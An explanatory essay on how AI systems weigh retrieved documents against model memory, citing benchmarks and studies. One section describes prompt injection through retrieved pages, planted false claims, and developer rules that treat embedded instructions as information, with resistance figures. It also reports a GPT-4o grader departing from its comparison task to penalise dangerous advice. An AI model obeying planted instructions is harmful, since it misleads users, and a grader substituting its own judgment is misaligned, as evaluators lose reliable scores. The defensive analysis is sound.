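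A document's influence on a model is a poor measure of its quality. Augenstein reports that models made more use of evidence that came from fact-checking sites or was published after the claim, which are sensible preferences. But they also favoured text that resembled the query, and used long documents less faithfully. References to outside sources, which a careful reader might value, were barely related to whether models used a document. No single trait identified the cases where retrieval failed, and a separate comparison of techniques for adjusting how models use context found none that was clearly best.

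### Planted text and developers' rules

A source's average accuracy is a poor guide when somebody is trying to mislead the system. A search tool could be right 95% of the time and still be wrong on the few questions that an attacker has targeted. The model's memory offers some protection because text planted today can't change weights that are already trained. When a retrieved page contradicts the model's memory of a long-settled fact, that is a reason to check where the page came from, especially if somebody would benefit from a false answer.

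OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which set out how each company's models should behave, address one part of this problem. Under both, models should treat instructions inside retrieved material as information, not as orders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model on how the Model Spec's principles apply in real situations and on recognising prompt injections, attempts to redirect a model through such instructions.

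Measured resistance to injections from outside content has improved greatly, rising from 96.23% to 99.79% on OpenAI's internal test. In a separate benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

These tests measure whether a model follows planted instructions, not whether it accepts planted claims. A page that gives Lyon as the capital of France, for example, contains no instruction. A system that ignores instructions in retrieved text therefore still needs the decision rule to determine how much weight to give the text's claims.

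### When the task settles the matter

Some requests specify which source to use. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the task while keeping the underlying facts the same. They took questions with at least two acceptable answers and identified the answer each model consistently gave. They then supplied a passage that supported this answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For instance, if a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a rolling boulder, the plausible alternative was Mars's gravity and the absurd one was a dance party.

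The passages appeared in five tasks:

- Copying: extract a sentence that answers the question.
- Context only: answer from the passage, whatever the model believes.
- Memory only: ignore the passage and answer from memory.
- Both sources: give the passage's answer and the remembered one.
- RAG: read two contradictory passages and report both answers.

Conflict had little effect on copying but lowered scores on the other tasks. On the memory-only task, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a supporting passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with a supporting one.

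The fall to 33.7% reflects a failure to follow instructions more than a loss of accuracy. The plausible passages came from the datasets' other accepted answers, so GPT-5.2 may often have replaced one defensible answer with another, even though it had been told to ignore the passage. Under a similar instruction in the three-regime study, GPT-5.5 rarely adopted a bare false sentence. The models and prompts differ, but a realistic passage is probably harder to ignore than a bare false sentence.

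Sun and colleagues also found that adding an explanation to the plausible passage helped on the context-only task but hurt on the memory-only task. Repeating the passage until it was about as long as the explained version also helped on the context-only task, but did little harm on the memory-only task. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not the ranking of the three kinds of passage. A developer therefore can't rely on wording alone to keep the unwanted source from influencing the answer. Removing the document from the prompt, as the memory path does, is a more reliable way to get an answer from memory.

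Summarising is a context-only task. In an earlier example, a retrieved document put Turkey's 2023 economic growth at 2.8%, while official statistics initially put it at 4.5%. A faithful summary of the document has to report 2.8%. It could note the official figure, but silently changing the number would misrepresent the document. If a user instead asks how fast Turkey's economy grew in 2023, the system should weigh the document against other evidence and may well answer 4.5%.

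Benchmarks make the same distinction. FACTS Grounding has 1,719 examples that require a detailed answer based strictly on a supplied document, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives separate scores for this task, answering from memory, and answering by search, then averages them with the score from an image test. A change that makes a model follow its context more closely could raise one of these scores and lower another, so the average is of little use for choosing an arbitration rule.

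Grading is another context-only task, and it affects the evidence on conflicts because researchers often use a model to judge whether an answer matches a reference. On 50 examples, Sun and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 between GPT-4o and a human grader, compared with 0.90 between humans, where 1 is perfect agreement. One question asked whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The response agreed but repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. That warning would be useful to someone with a toothache, but marking the response wrong was a mistake because the grader only had to compare it with the reference.

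Many requests don't specify the source so clearly. A tenant who uploads a lease and asks "How much notice do I have to give?" might want the notice period in the lease or the one the law requires. If the two differ, the system should ask which one the tenant meant or give both, because estimating which source is more accurate won't show what the tenant meant.

### The case for deferring to documents

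Retrieved documents have advantages that accuracy scores don't measure. A reader can open them, see who published them and when, and look for mistakes. The operator of a search index can remove a false page the same day. Documents are also the only source of a company's internal rules or yesterday's news.

The main objection to deferring to retrieved evidence is that whoever wrote the page controls the answer. Deference can reduce accuracy even when nobody is acting in bad faith. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5.3 points on TriviaQA when it received Google results, and Wang and colleagues found that about 91 of every 1,000 questions had a right answer from memory and a wrong one from retrieval. A link to the source lets readers check the answer, but they may not do so.

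This objection is strongest for the open web and for well-known facts, and much weaker for a collection that somebody maintains and checks, such as a medical library or a set of product manuals. Deferring to the retrieved documents is a good default for such collections, and for recent events if the documents are current and come from more than one independent source. For old, familiar facts on the open web, the Google results suggest that deferring is slightly worse than trusting the model's memory.

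### The case for trusting memory

A model's memory combines a very large number of texts, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a consensus of the training data. A false page retrieved at question time has to compete with all of those texts. An attacker who publishes a new page can't change what the model has already learned. The model can also answer from memory when the search returns nothing useful.

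However, a model cannot reliably tell when a remembered answer has gone out of date. High confidence in an answer such as Argentina is evidence that many texts once supported it, but the answer may have changed since. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly answered 12% of Braintrust's questions about December 2025 events from memory, so a system that preferred memory would have been wrong on most of them.

Memory should take priority over retrieved evidence on facts that were settled well before training ended and that many texts cover, such as the capital of France. Many texts also cover the current World Cup champion, but the answer changes over time, so plenty of old text names the wrong team.

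### The case for showing both answers

A system can give both answers, with their sources and dates, and let the user decide. This is the natural response when a question has more than one acceptable answer or the request could refer to either source. It also helps when the user has information the system lacks, such as which edition of a manual applies.

Suppose the system would pick the right answer to a particular conflict with probability $p$. A user who sees both answers would pick the right one with probability $u$, at a cost in time and attention of $k$, measured as a fraction of the value of a right answer. Showing both is worthwhile if

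$$u - k > p$$

With $u = 0.85$ and $k = 0.05$ (invented numbers), the system should show both answers whenever its own chance of choosing correctly is below 80%. A doctor checking a dose might have a high $u$ and a low $k$, because they don't mind the extra reading. Someone who asks a voice assistant for a quick fact probably has a low $u$ and a high $k$.

The most serious objection concerns $u$. People usually ask because they don't know the answer, so giving them two may only leave them to choose between them. It can also make a planted claim look credible. "Paris or Lyon, depending on the source" is a worse answer than "Paris", even though the sources do disagree. At the rate that Wang and colleagues measured, a system that reported every conflict would add a notice to at least one answer in five, and to more once it included conflicts in which both answers were wrong. Users would probably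 learn to skip the notices.

The formula already excludes many of these cases because $p$ is close to 1, as it is for Paris. For the rest, the notice can be short and include a recommendation: "Spain won the 2026 final, according to PBS News. The model answered Argentina, but its training data ends before the final." The dates explain why the answers differ, which raises $u$ with little extra text.

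Current models don't reliably produce such notices, even when the task calls for them. In Sun and colleagues' RAG task, where a full answer had to report both sides, GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 59.7 when the contradictions were plausible. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.2. A dual-path system already has the two answers as separate text, so ordinary software can print both with their sources, and the model doesn't have to detect the disagreement.

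The same software can record every disagreement, including those the user never sees. An operator can check a sample of them to learn how often each source was right on each kind of question, which the decision rule depends on.
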